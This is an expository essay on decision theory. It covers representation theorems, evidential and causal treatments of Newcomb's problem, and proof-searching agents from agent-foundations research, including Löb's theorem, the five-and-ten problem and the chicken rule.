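In a less fanciful version, Meacham and Weisberg define a score f = 1/(1 − p) − 2, which rises with the probability p (and is infinite when p is 1). The walker with the umbrella had credences of 0.7 in no rain and 0.3 in rain, so the corresponding scores are 4/3 and −4/7. One score is negative, and the two don't add up to 1. But if her actual degrees of belief are these scores, and she weights each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2), she will make the same choices as the original walker. Her preferences fit the theorem, although her degrees of belief violate the probability axioms and she doesn't use them to calculate an expected utility in the ordinary sense.

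To close the gap, the theorist can assume what Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy, which says that if someone's preferences have a unique representation of this kind, it describes her actual credences and utilities. They argue that this assumption is either unsupported or trivial. As a claim about psychology it lacks evidence, because real people break the axioms. Most people break them in Allais's lotteries, and many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. Nobody has observed how the minds of perfectly consistent choosers work. As a definition, Representation Accuracy needs no evidence, but then anyone who has credences and utilities automatically maximizes expected utility, and telling her that she should is pointless.

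Dekel and Lipman (2021) take prediction and understanding to be the aims of positive economic theory, which studies how people actually choose. An economist who only wants to predict choices could use the walker's probabilities without caring whether she thinks in scores, but philosophers who want a theory of rational belief do have to care.

David Christensen defends the theorems by replacing the psychological assumption with the norm that someone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. An agent whose preferences obey the axioms would then have only one rational set of credences, the one in the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem shows only that no other *probability* function fits the agent's preferences. The scores rank events in the same order as the probabilities, so they satisfy Christensen's norm equally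 well.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda accepted that an agent's preferences have many representations. As Meacham and Weisberg present his view, published in 2000, the only real features of her beliefs are those that all these representations share. On this view, she may really think A more likely than B, but the size of the difference, say 0.5, depends on the theorist's choice of numbers, as a temperature reading depends on the choice of scale. Rules about order then replace the probability axioms. For instance, someone who thinks rain likelier than snow must also think "rain or a dry day" likelier than "snow or a dry day", since a dry day excludes both. Meacham and Weisberg think this view gives up too much. Deciding whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien takes no thought, while deciding between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes a little.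 They think such differences reflect how much more likely one thing seems than another.

Savage's method can recover part of this loss. It measures an event against, say, a thousand nearly equally likely pieces, using only comparisons of likelihood. If the agent thinks A more likely than 900 of those pieces together and B less likely than 10 of them, she thinks A much more likely than B. But this method needs Savage's rich supply of events, and it does not help Jeffrey. In his theory, A and not-A can be equally likely in one description while one is three times as likely as the other in another description, so on Zynda's test there would often be no fact about which the agent thinks more likely.

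Joyce's modest use of representation theorems seems to me the most defensible. He holds that no decision theory is complete without such a theorem, because it shows what the global requirement to maximize expected utility implies for particular beliefs and desires. But he rejects reducing rational belief to rational desire, and treats the agent's comparisons of likelihood as facts in their own right.

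### From "has" to "ought"

Even if people have real credences and utilities, a representation theorem does not support the norm that they should maximize expected utility relative to them. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Jones assigns the highest expected utility to drinking the aged whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. If the axioms are all that rationality requires, he has done nothing wrong, because his preferences match those of some possible puritan who maximizes expected utility.

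Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, reverses the order of explanation by starting with probabilities and utilities and asking which preferences an agent who has them should form. He first assumes dominance, so the agent should prefer one act to another if it gives a better outcome in every state. He then adds cases in which she should be indifferent between two acts. In one of these, the first act is better than the second by some amount in certain states and worse by the same amount in other states that have the same total probability.

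The umbrella case illustrates how much these two principles imply. Suppose there are ten equally probable states, seven dry and three wet. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10 in each dry state and 0 in each wet one. The walker should be indifferent to a trade that lowers the utility by 1 in three of the dry states and raises it by 1 in the three wet states. After seven such trades, spread evenly over the dry states, she has an act worth 7 in every state. Taking the umbrella is worth 8 in every state, so it dominates that act, and she should prefer it to leaving the umbrella at home.

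Easwaran uses numerical probabilities and utilities to recover every preference between acts with finite expected utilities, and some between acts whose expected utilities are infinite or undefined. He also proves that the steps never conflict, whereas Savage and Jeffrey assume consistent preferences from the start. Still, his argument depends mostly on the trade-offs. Someone who cares about avoiding the worst outcome will not treat a loss of 1 from 10 and a gain of 1 from 0 as equal, even when the units already measure how much she values each outcome. Easwaran suggests that a modified version could accommodate such people, and he does not claim to have refuted the orthodox approach. He offers an argument for the norm that applies to Jones, who has the utilities but ignores them.

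### Why Demski prefers Jeffrey's setting

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, recommends Jeffrey's theory to agent-foundations researchers for a different reason. Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe and that a computable utility function gives each configuration a number. He would rather start from what the agent can think about, which includes tables and chairs as well as quarks. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent needs values only for events the agent can think about, not for whole worlds, and Bolker's atomless algebra contains no complete worlds.

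The requirement that utility be computable excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets utility 10 for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never presses. A program that reads through the agent's history can return 10 once it finds the day of the press. If the agent never presses, the program searches forever and never returns −10.

An agent of Jeffrey's kind can instead estimate the prospect's value and revise the estimate as the days pass. Suppose it starts with probability 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. It can calculate with simple arithmetic that the prospect is worth 0 at the start, −3.33 after one day without a press, and −6 after two. Demski notes that an agent with such doubts would press the button at once.

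A reviewer of the post found the case weak and complained that Demski never writes down the mathematical definition of the framework. The reviewer also changed the example so that a computer picks a program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button ever goes down. Replacing a utility function with expectations therefore helps only when the expectations are computable. Demski's preferred version uses logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

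In comments on the earlier post, Demski gives a reason that this objection does not defeat. People find it fairly easy to compare events and nearly impossible to compare descriptions of entire worlds, and Jeffrey's theory requires only comparisons that fit the agent's current beliefs. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds that an agent who is part of the world should be able to have beliefs about its own acts, which Savage's separation of acts from states prevents. In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences can fit more than one pairing of probabilities and values. Demski considers this realistic and describes axioms that exclude it, such as Savage's, as "cheating". This non-uniqueness is a serious limitation for an engineer who hopes to infer a machine's beliefs from its choices.

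*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) also extends the framework to model agents who refine their values as well as their beliefs, and proves a theorem about what such refinement is worth.

### Newcomb's problem without a choice of table

Savage's theory gave opposite answers to Newcomb's problem depending on which states went into the table. In Jeffrey's theory the choice of states makes no difference. Dividing "I take only the opaque box" by what the predictor forecast gives the same two possibilities as dividing it by whether the predictor was right, with conditional probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in Savage's second table.

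It does not follow that she should take one box. Jeffrey's original rule was to choose the act with the highest value, which is evidential decision theory. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates that rule from Jeffrey's framework, which a causal decision theorist can use with a different rule. Broome likewise thinks Jeffrey's theory is sound as an account of which proposition would be better if true, but open to serious objection as an account of what to do.

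His example is a government deciding whether to expand the money supply when the public has probably predicted its decision. Expanding is better whatever the public expects. If the public expects no expansion, expanding increases employment; if it expects expansion, expanding causes inflation, but holding back causes a depression. But since the public has probably predicted the decision, expanding will probably bring inflation and holding back will probably bring no change. News that the government will hold back is therefore better than news that it will expand, although most of the economists Broome cites would tell it to expand.

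A one-boxer's preferences also don't reveal whether she believes the story. Suppose her credence that she will take one box is 1/2, and she values no prospect at $1,001,000 or more below her average prospect. Using Bolker's transformation, an observer could represent the same preferences with credences on which the predictor is right about 99.7% of the time for one-boxers and 97.1% for two-boxers.

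To get an answer to Newcomb's problem from Jeffrey's theory, someone has to supply:

- the conditional credences of 0.99, which come from the story and which her preferences alone may not fix;
- a rule for choosing, since ranking propositions by value does not settle whether to perform the most valuable act;
- a credence above zero in each act, because an agent who is certain that she will take one box has no value for taking both;
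- a scale of value in dollars, and a supply of propositions that she can divide without end.

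## How causal decision theory defines "what would happen if"

In Jeffrey's framework, the news that the agent takes only the opaque box is worth $990,000. Causal decision theorists can accept that figure but deny that it is a reason to take only that box. David Lewis, an early defender of causal decision theory (CDT), called one-boxing an irrational policy of "managing the news", because the agent cannot control what the good news is about. CDT therefore replaces the probability of a state *given* an act with the agent's opinion about what would happen *if* she performed the act. Its defenders have defined that "if" in several ways.

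What matters in CDT is what an agent can influence, so the usual slogan, "choose the act expected to bring about the best results", is slightly wrong. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes someone who wants a window broken and sees another person's rock already flying towards it. If he throws his own rock, it will deflect the first one and break the window. The breaking would then be an effect of his throw, but he has no influence over whether the window breaks, because it will break whatever he does. Throwing only wastes his effort. The formulas below all handle this case correctly because they compare what would happen under each act.

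### Counterfactual conditionals

Robert Stalnaker proposed the earliest version in a letter in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. It uses counterfactual conditionals, written A □→ O and read "if she did A, O would happen". The expected utility of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ Oᵢ) · V(Oᵢ),

where V(Oᵢ) is how much she values outcome Oᵢ. The drinker at the party, for example, has more credence in "if I drank, I would have an accident" than in "if I stayed sober, I would have an accident", so the formula favors staying sober.

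Stalnaker had already defined the conditional as true if O holds in the nearest possible world in which she does A, meaning the one most like the actual world. His definition takes nearness as primitive.

In Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box would be full if she took only that box, and q her credence that it would be full if she took both. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

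U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better whenever p exceeds q by less than 0.001. If she holds the contents of the box fixed when she supposes each act, p and q both equal x, her credence that the box is full. Taking both is then worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever x is.

The formula does not make p and q equal, however. Gallow imagines a perfect predictor and an agent who has taken both boxes and left with $1,000. Many people can hear each of these sentences as true:

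- If she had taken one box, the predictor would have forecast that, and she would have got $1,000,000.
- If she had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing, and she would have got nothing.

The first sentence "backtracks", since it reasons from the act to what must have come before it. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who backtracks would put p at 0.99 and q at 0.01. The Gibbard–Harper formula would then give her $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same figures that evidential decision theory gives.

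Causal theorists need the second reading. David Lewis argued in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that counterfactuals are vague, that people ordinarily resolve the vagueness by keeping the past as it was, and that they backtrack only in special contexts. This is open to question as a claim about English. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who can truly say that if he had got up at 6 a.m. he would have gone to bed at 10 p.m. But the same paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they want, which makes their formula a technical definition that ordinary usage can neither support nor refute.

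With that stipulation, the answer no longer depends on the choice of table, as it did in Savage's theory. Suppose the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". If she took one box, the predictor would be right if and only if the box is full, which has probability x. If she took both, it would be right if and only if the box is empty, which has probability 1 − x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that two-boxing is still worth more, since its value is 1,000(1 − x) + 1,001,000x, which again equals 1,000,000x + 1,000.

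The formula does fail when there is no fact about which outcome an act would produce. In another of Gallow's examples, someone offers a bet that costs $100 to enter and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nobody tosses the coin, it may be false that the coin would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails. Both conditionals then get probability zero, so the formula gives the bet an expected utility of zero, the same as refusing it, even though anyone who takes the bet loses at least $99.

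### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's own version of CDT, published in 1981, avoids this result. A dependency hypothesis, as he defines it, is a complete account of which of the agent's concerns depend causally on her present act, and in what way. She divides her credence among these hypotheses, and

U(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) · V(A & Kᵢ),

where V is Jeffrey's value, the average over the ways in which A and Kᵢ could be true together. One such hypothesis about the coin is "if I took the bet, heads would have a chance of one half". On that hypothesis the bet is worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, as it should be.

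An agent who believes the Newcomb story considers two hypotheses about the opaque box. Either it is full whatever she does, or it is empty whatever she does. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under each hypothesis, so it is worth $1,000 more overall.

Suppose she also gives a small credence, k, to a third hypothesis: that the contents depend on her choice and will match it. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000k − 1,000 more than two-boxing, so she should take one box if k is above 0.001. Lewis's rule therefore recommends two-boxing only to someone who is almost certain that her choice does not affect the box. In the story she is certain of this, but an agent who had only watched the predictor succeed a thousand times might not be.

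The states must be dependency hypotheses. Lewis pointed out that if each state instead consists of worlds with equal utility, every act gets the same expected utility, because the states already include whatever difference the act would make. He therefore used causal dependence to identify the right partition, or way of dividing up the possibilities.

Lewis tried to define dependency hypotheses as sets of conditionals about what the objective chances would be if the agent performed each act, though he accepted this definition "not without misgivings". Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid unanalyzed counterfactuals, so he took influence as his basic notion where Lewis took counterfactuals. Skyrms defined each hypothesis as a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence. Lewis considered such differences "small matters" beside the rule the theories share. Armendt, who counted four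 versions of CDT, considered them alike in spirit but thought the differences philosophically significant.

### Imaging

Howard Sobel and James Joyce assume less than Lewis. They use an imaging function, which takes a world W and an act A and returns a probability distribution W_A over worlds in which she does A. If she already does A in W, the usual choice is to leave W's probability where it is. Otherwise the function moves it to one or more nearby worlds in which she does A. Her credence in C on the supposition of A is then

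P_A(C) = Σ P(W) · W_A(C),

and the expected utility of A is Σ P_A(W) · V(W).

Suppose that before deciding, she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. The table compares ordinary conditional probability with two ways of imaging on the act of taking one box.

| World | Credence | Conditional on one-boxing | Image, same contents | Image, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
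| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning discards the two-boxing worlds and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The first kind of imaging moves each two-boxing world's probability to the one-boxing world with the same box contents, so the 0.495 from "both boxes, empty" goes to "one box, empty". One-boxing is then worth $500,000, and by the same method two-boxing is worth $501,000.

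The second kind of imaging counts worlds as close if the predictor is right in both or wrong in both. The 0.495 now goes to "one box, full", because the predictor is right in that world too. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. This meets the mathematical requirements for an imaging function, but a causal theorist rejects it because taking one box instead of two doesn't put a million dollars in a box.

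*Decision and foreknowledge* makes that requirement part of the interpretation by reading the function as a measure of an act's causal tendency to bring about each world. Joyce prefers to read it as how likely each world *would* be if the agent performed the act. He thinks that even the chances may be indeterminate. In a passage Gallow quotes, he says that if a couple had one more child than they ever actually have, there is no definite chance that the child would become a dentist. He therefore sets only limits on P_A(C), which must be at least the expected chance that C would have if the agent did A, and at most one minus the expected chance that not-C would have. For someone sure that there is no definite chance of the child becoming a dentist, the limits are 0 and 1, so they allow any credence.

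Gallow proves that, given some assumptions about outcomes and chances, the formulas of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Sobel and Joyce agree when each act has a determinate outcome. The formulas agree in Newcomb's problem, provided that each theorist holds the contents of the boxes fixed.

### Intervening on a causal graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents causal relations with a graph. Each variable is a point, with an arrow to every variable it directly influences. In a simple graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition has arrows to her act and to the predictor's forecast. The forecast has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act both have arrows to her payoff.

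Pearl distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value, which he writes with the operator "do". To calculate the effect of do(one-boxing), a theorist deletes every arrow that points into the act, sets the act to one-boxing, and leaves the rest of the graph alone. The expected utility of an act is then

U(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | do(A)) · V(Oᵢ).

Suppose the agent gives equal credence to having a one-boxing and a two-boxing disposition, she always acts on her disposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. If she *observes* herself taking one box, she learns her disposition, and the probability that the box is full is 0.99. If she *sets* her act to one-boxing, the deleted arrow no longer carries information back to her disposition, so

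P(full | do(one-boxing)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

The probability is also 0.5 for do(two-boxing), so two-boxing again wins by $1,000.

Given a graph and its probabilities, the operator is completely explicit, and a program could apply it. But the graph is an extra ingredient in the decision problem, as Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The correlation between act and forecast does not determine the graph. A direct arrow from the act to the forecast would fit that correlation equally well, and do(one-boxing) would then give a probability of 0.99. The order of events rules out such an arrow if causes cannot come after their effects. In other cases a theorist may have data, and Kocurek mentions that methods exist for discovering causal structure.

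Another approach starts with the agent's choices. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, show that if her preferences among interventions obey certain axioms, an observer can recover her causal judgments from them. The theorist then doesn't have to specify the causal graph in advance. But the recovered graph represents the agent's beliefs about what causes what, which may be wrong.

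### Joyce's representation theorem

Evidential theorists could use Bolker's theorem to ground their theory in preferences, and for years causal theorists had nothing as good. In 1984 Gibbard adapted Savage's theorem by adding two conditions. The agent must be certain what each act would lead to in each state, in every respect she cares about, and certain that the states do not depend counterfactually on her act. The second is the independence condition that Savage's own language could not express. Joyce does not object to adding beliefs in this way, but the adapted theorem still requires Savage's constant acts.

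Armendt built on a theory by Peter Fishburn, in which an agent ranks acts under various hypotheses. Joyce objects that Fishburn's theorem requires "mitigators", acts that can make up for anything. One such act would have to leave the agent indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace. Joyce also can't see where causation enters Armendt's conditions.

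Joyce's own theorem, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), takes two rankings as its starting point. One compares how likely propositions are on different suppositions, for instance whether X is more likely supposing C than Y is supposing D. The other compares how desirable they are. If the rankings satisfy his axioms, they have a numerical representation with a supposition function P(X ‖ C), read "the probability of X on the supposition that C". It meets three conditions:

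- Coherence: for each C, the numbers P(X ‖ C) obey the laws of probability.
- Certainty: P(C ‖ C) = 1, so whatever she supposes becomes certain.
- Regularity: P(X ‖ C) ≥ P(X & C), so supposing C never takes probability away from worlds in which C already holds.

The value of X on the supposition that C is Jeffrey's average, calculated with these probabilities:

V(X ‖ C) = Σ P(W & X ‖ C) · u(W) / P(X ‖ C).

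The supposition function is unique, and the values are unique except for their unit and zero point. Bolker's theorem usually allows many probability functions, but Joyce's ranking of likelihoods excludes all but one.

Joyce's proof first treats each supposition separately. The agent's beliefs and desires on the supposition that she takes one box must satisfy the same axioms as her beliefs and desires when she supposes nothing. A version of Bolker's theorem therefore gives her a probability function and a scale of value for that supposition, and another pair for the supposition that she takes both. Nothing yet relates the zeros and units of the two scales. To link them, Joyce finds two prospects on one scale that the agent ranks equal to two on the other. If prospects worth 10 and 0 on the first scale match prospects worth 50 and 30 on the second, then halving the second scale's numbers and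 subtracting 15 converts them to the first. An axiom guarantees a chain of such links between any two suppositions.

With a single scale, an agent can compare the value of one-boxing, supposing she one-boxes, with the value of two-boxing, supposing she two-boxes. Joyce concludes that evidential and causal theorists agree about value. Both measure an act by how good the news of it would be, but evidential theorists assess that news using the beliefs the agent would have on *learning* that she performs the act, while causal theorists use her beliefs about how things *would be* if she performed it.

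The general theorem is compatible with both perspectives. With the credences in the imaging table, the three conditions allow the probability that the box is full to be anything from 0.495 to 0.995 on the supposition of one-boxing, and from 0.005 to 0.505 on the supposition of two-boxing. The causal theorist's values (0.5 and 0.5) and the evidential theorist's (0.99 and 0.01) both fall within those ranges. Joyce says that each side must add its own constraints. An evidential theorist adds an axiom that turns supposition into conditional probability, while a causal theorist can "impose whatever conditions she thinks necessary" to capture the agent's causal beliefs.

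The theorem still helps both sides. It gives causal theorists the kind of foundation their rivals already had. Evidential theorists gain a way to value acts that an agent is certain she will not perform, which Jeffrey's original formula could not do. Joyce suggests that they use Alfréd Rényi and Karl Popper's generalized conditional probability, which can have a value even when the condition has probability zero. This lets someone irrevocably committed to taking both boxes still think that taking one would be better news. Joyce expects any reasonable decision theory to fit this general form, which raises the question of whether functional decision theory does.

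### Whether the definitions settle a case

Causal theorists deliberately left some of this open. Gallow says that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce wanted people with different theories of causation to be able to accept the same rule of choice. The rule itself specifies precisely how an agent should combine her causal opinions with her values. With Lewis's formula, we can also calculate how much doubt about the causal story would make one-boxing better.

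But the rule does not supply the causal opinions. Gallow writes that causal theorists want their theory to recommend two-boxing, so it is important that they read their counterfactuals in the way that holds the forecast fixed. He says this reading holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice causally influences. A theorist who then uses those counterfactuals to define influence, as Lewis and Joyce prefer to, gives a circular definition. The circularity may be harmless if people already agree about what influences what, but the definition cannot settle cases where they disagree.

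In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz discusses such a case, due to Cian Dorr. Frank has devoted his life to defending a theory of the laws of nature. The theory is true, and it is deterministic, meaning that the laws and the past together leave only one possible future. He is considering a $1,000 donation to charity that he will not make. If he had made it, either the laws or the past would have been different. On Lewis's standard, the past stays fixed and the laws differ. Frank's life's work would then have been a mistake, so Gibbard and Harper's formula implies that he should not donate, which is absurd. Dorr keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary, but then the formula has the same absurd implication for someone who has devoted his life to a very specific hypothesis about the past.

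Sobel's conditional counts a change only if the change would be a causal consequence of the act. Schwarz argues that this restriction, though it seems to help, either changes nothing or distorts the calculation. If an entire world is never a causal consequence of an act, Sobel's formula weights each world only by the agent's credence that it is actual. Someone who is 90% sure that she will take 50 cents instead of a dollar would then value the 50 cents at 45 cents and the dollar at 10 cents, so by this formula she should take the 50 cents. If entire worlds always count as consequences, the theory is the same as Gibbard and Harper's.

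Gallow rejects both of the conditionals that cause Frank's trouble, arguing that Frank's choice influences neither the laws nor the past. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes judging an act by the worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect. Both proposals start from a judgment about what Frank can affect. That judgment seems obviously correct, and more secure than any theory of nearness, but it is an input to the definition.

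Newcomb's problem is easier than Frank's, because it is part of the story that nothing the agent does can change what is in the box. Two competent readers who agree to use a causal "if" will therefore put the same number in both rows and get the same answer, so CDT does well here by the standard of explicit definition. But it gives a one-boxer no reason to use a causal "if", and agent-foundations researchers complain that someone has to supply the causal structure by hand.

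To get an answer to Newcomb's problem from CDT, someone has to supply:

- a decision to assess acts by causal supposition, which Joyce's general theorem leaves open;
- the judgment that her choice does not influence the contents of the box, in the form of a reading of the conditional, a set of dependency hypotheses, a measure of closeness or a graph without a certain arrow;
- a preference for more money over less, though not a credence that the box is full, since two-boxing wins whatever that credence is.

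## Programs that choose by searching for proofs

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted on LessWrong, described an agent that works out the consequences of its acts from source code, without a causal graph. The agent and its world are both deterministic computer programs, and the agent has the source code of both. The world program calls the agent program and returns a number, the agent's utility. The agent chooses by searching for proofs about what the world returns if the agent returns one act or another. Slepnev drew on Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) and on work by Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov, and claimed credit only for the formalization.

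### Newcomb's problem in code

With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem is a short program.

```
def world():
    forecast = agent()
    if forecast == ONE: opaque = 1000000
    else:               opaque = 0
    choice = agent()
    if choice == ONE: return opaque
    else:             return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor is perfect because it runs the agent's program. The agent can't find its payoff by running `world()`, since `world()` would call `agent()`, which would call `world()` again, and neither call would finish. The agent instead searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA).

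```
def agent():
    best_act = BOTH
    best_u = minus infinity
    for every PA proof of at most N symbols:
        if it proves "agent() = a → world() = u" and u > best_u:
            best_act = a
            best_u = u
    return best_act
```

The program has to mention itself inside the quotation marks. Programmers can do this with quining, a technique for writing a program that reconstructs its own text.

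The proof that leads the agent to take one box needs only the code of `world()`:

1. Suppose agent() = ONE.
2. Then forecast = ONE and choice = ONE, because both lines call the same program.
3. Since forecast = ONE, opaque = 1,000,000.
4. Since choice = ONE, world() returns opaque.
5. So agent() = ONE → world() = 1,000,000.

A similar proof shows that agent() = BOTH → world() = 1,000. The agent compares the two numbers and returns ONE.

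One worry is that the arrow in PA is much weaker than the "if" of causal decision theory. The sentence "X → Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. Since the agent in fact takes one box, "agent() = BOTH → world() = 5,000,000" is true. If the agent found a proof of it, it would take both boxes.

Slepnev answers that it cannot find one. Let u be the largest number in any conditional the agent proves, and let a be the act in that conditional. The agent returns a, so the "if" part is true. PA proves only truths, so `world()` returns u. The agent therefore always receives the largest payoff it has proved for any act. In Newcomb's problem that payoff is at least 1,000,000 once N is large enough for the five-line proof, and `world()` returns that much only if the agent one-boxes.

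The predictor need not run an exact copy of the agent. Nesov pointed out in the comments that `world()` could contain two differently written programs and never mention `agent()`. If PA can prove that both always return what `agent()` returns, the agent will still find the right conditionals. In a causal graph, someone would have to draw that connection by hand.

The limit N is the weak point, as Slepnev acknowledged a year later in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Nothing in the world program determines how large N should be. Without a limit, the search still needs a stopping rule, and if it stops at the first conditional it proves for each act, that conditional may be misleading.

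### Löb's theorem

The theorem that produces misleading conditionals concerns what PA can prove about its own proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence that amounts to "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem, as Levine states it, is that for any sentence φ,

if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only for sentences φ that it also proves outright. This may seem surprising, since the statement only expresses confidence in PA. When φ is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that if PA proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent.

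The proof uses three properties of the box, which Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, list among the derivability conditions:

- D1: If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- D2: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: PA proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which Gödel's methods supply. PA proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of these lines:

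1. □L → □(□L → φ), from the definition of L, by D1 and D2.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 1 by D2.
3. □L → □φ, from line 2 by D3.
4. □L → φ, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. L, because line 4 is what L is equivalent to.
6. □L, from line 5 by D1.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. This should be a very easy decision. Suppose also that the agent takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10.

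```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    if, for some x greater than y, PA proves
       "(agent() = 5 → world() = x) and (agent() = 10 → world() = y)":
        return 5
    return 10
```

Let P be the sentence "(agent() = 5 → world() = 5) and (agent() = 10 → world() = 0)", which is the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The agent's downfall runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
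2. Then the agent's test succeeds, because 5 is greater than 0, and the agent returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is true, because its "if" part is false.
5. So P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the source code, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

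Every sentence PA proved here is true, including the conditional that taking the $10 yields nothing, which is true only because the agent never takes the $10. PA also proves the sensible conditional, agent() = 10 → world() = 10, but the agent has already acted on the other one. Agent-foundations researchers call a conditional like the second half of P a spurious counterfactual.

Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the trap if N is large enough for it to find the sensible proof, because it collects every conditional before choosing the act with the largest payoff. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, from March 2012, Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger and describes an agent that falls into the trap. That agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if the proof is valid and shows one act to be best. The separate program searches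 for a proof that the worse act is best, and Löb's theorem guarantees that it finds one, so the agent takes the worse act even though it checks that the proof is valid.

Proof length does not reliably distinguish genuine proofs from spurious ones either. Slepnev imagines adding a long computation to the branch of the world program that pays 10. This lengthens the genuine proof that the branch pays 10, but the spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't involve working through that branch. An agent that tries short proofs first could then find the spurious one first. If the long branch paid 0, the same agent would choose correctly, but because of a spurious proof.

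Uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. A comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an agent that assigns probabilities to conditionals. The first act would yield 1,000 and the second 5, but the agent is 99% confident that the first would yield 1, so it takes the second and gets 5. The conditional "if I take the first act, I get 1" is then true because its "if" part is false, so checking whether the agent's confident beliefs were true wouldn't reveal the error.

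### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev's second model, of December 2011, has no limit on proof length. It gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any program would eventually stop. The agent can learn whether PA proves a sentence by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for a proof of that sentence would stop. The model also adds a rule, due to Nesov, that the agent applies first.

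```
def agent():
    for each act a:
        if PA proves "agent() ≠ a": return a
    for each act a:
        find a u such that PA proves "agent() = a → world() = u"
    return the act with the largest u
```

The first loop makes the agent do whatever PA proves it will not do. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. If PA proved "agent() ≠ a", the agent would do a, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA proves only truths, no such proof exists, so the agent never acts in this loop.

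PA therefore proves at most one payoff for each act. If it proved both agent() = 10 → world() = 0 and agent() = 10 → world() = 10, it would also prove agent() ≠ 10, because world() can't return two numbers. The rule excludes such a proof. The second conditional is easy to prove, so the first, which is spurious, has no proof. Step 2 of the five-and-ten derivation now fails, because a proof of P would make the agent take the $10. In Newcomb's problem, likewise, the only provable payoffs are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so the agent takes one box.

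PA itself cannot prove which act this agent takes, since it would then prove that the agent does not take the others. So although Slepnev's agent is deterministic, it could take any of the acts in the clear sense that PA rules none of them out.

The rule looks like a trick, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, investigated whether an agent could do without it. For each act, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one for which PA proves the conditional. Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent's choice depends only on the real payoffs and on the first payoff it tests for each act. In the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to the $10, it takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 is less than both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5. For example, it takes the $5 if it starts at 5 for the $5 and at 0 for the $10,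 but it takes the $10 if it starts at 10 for the $10.

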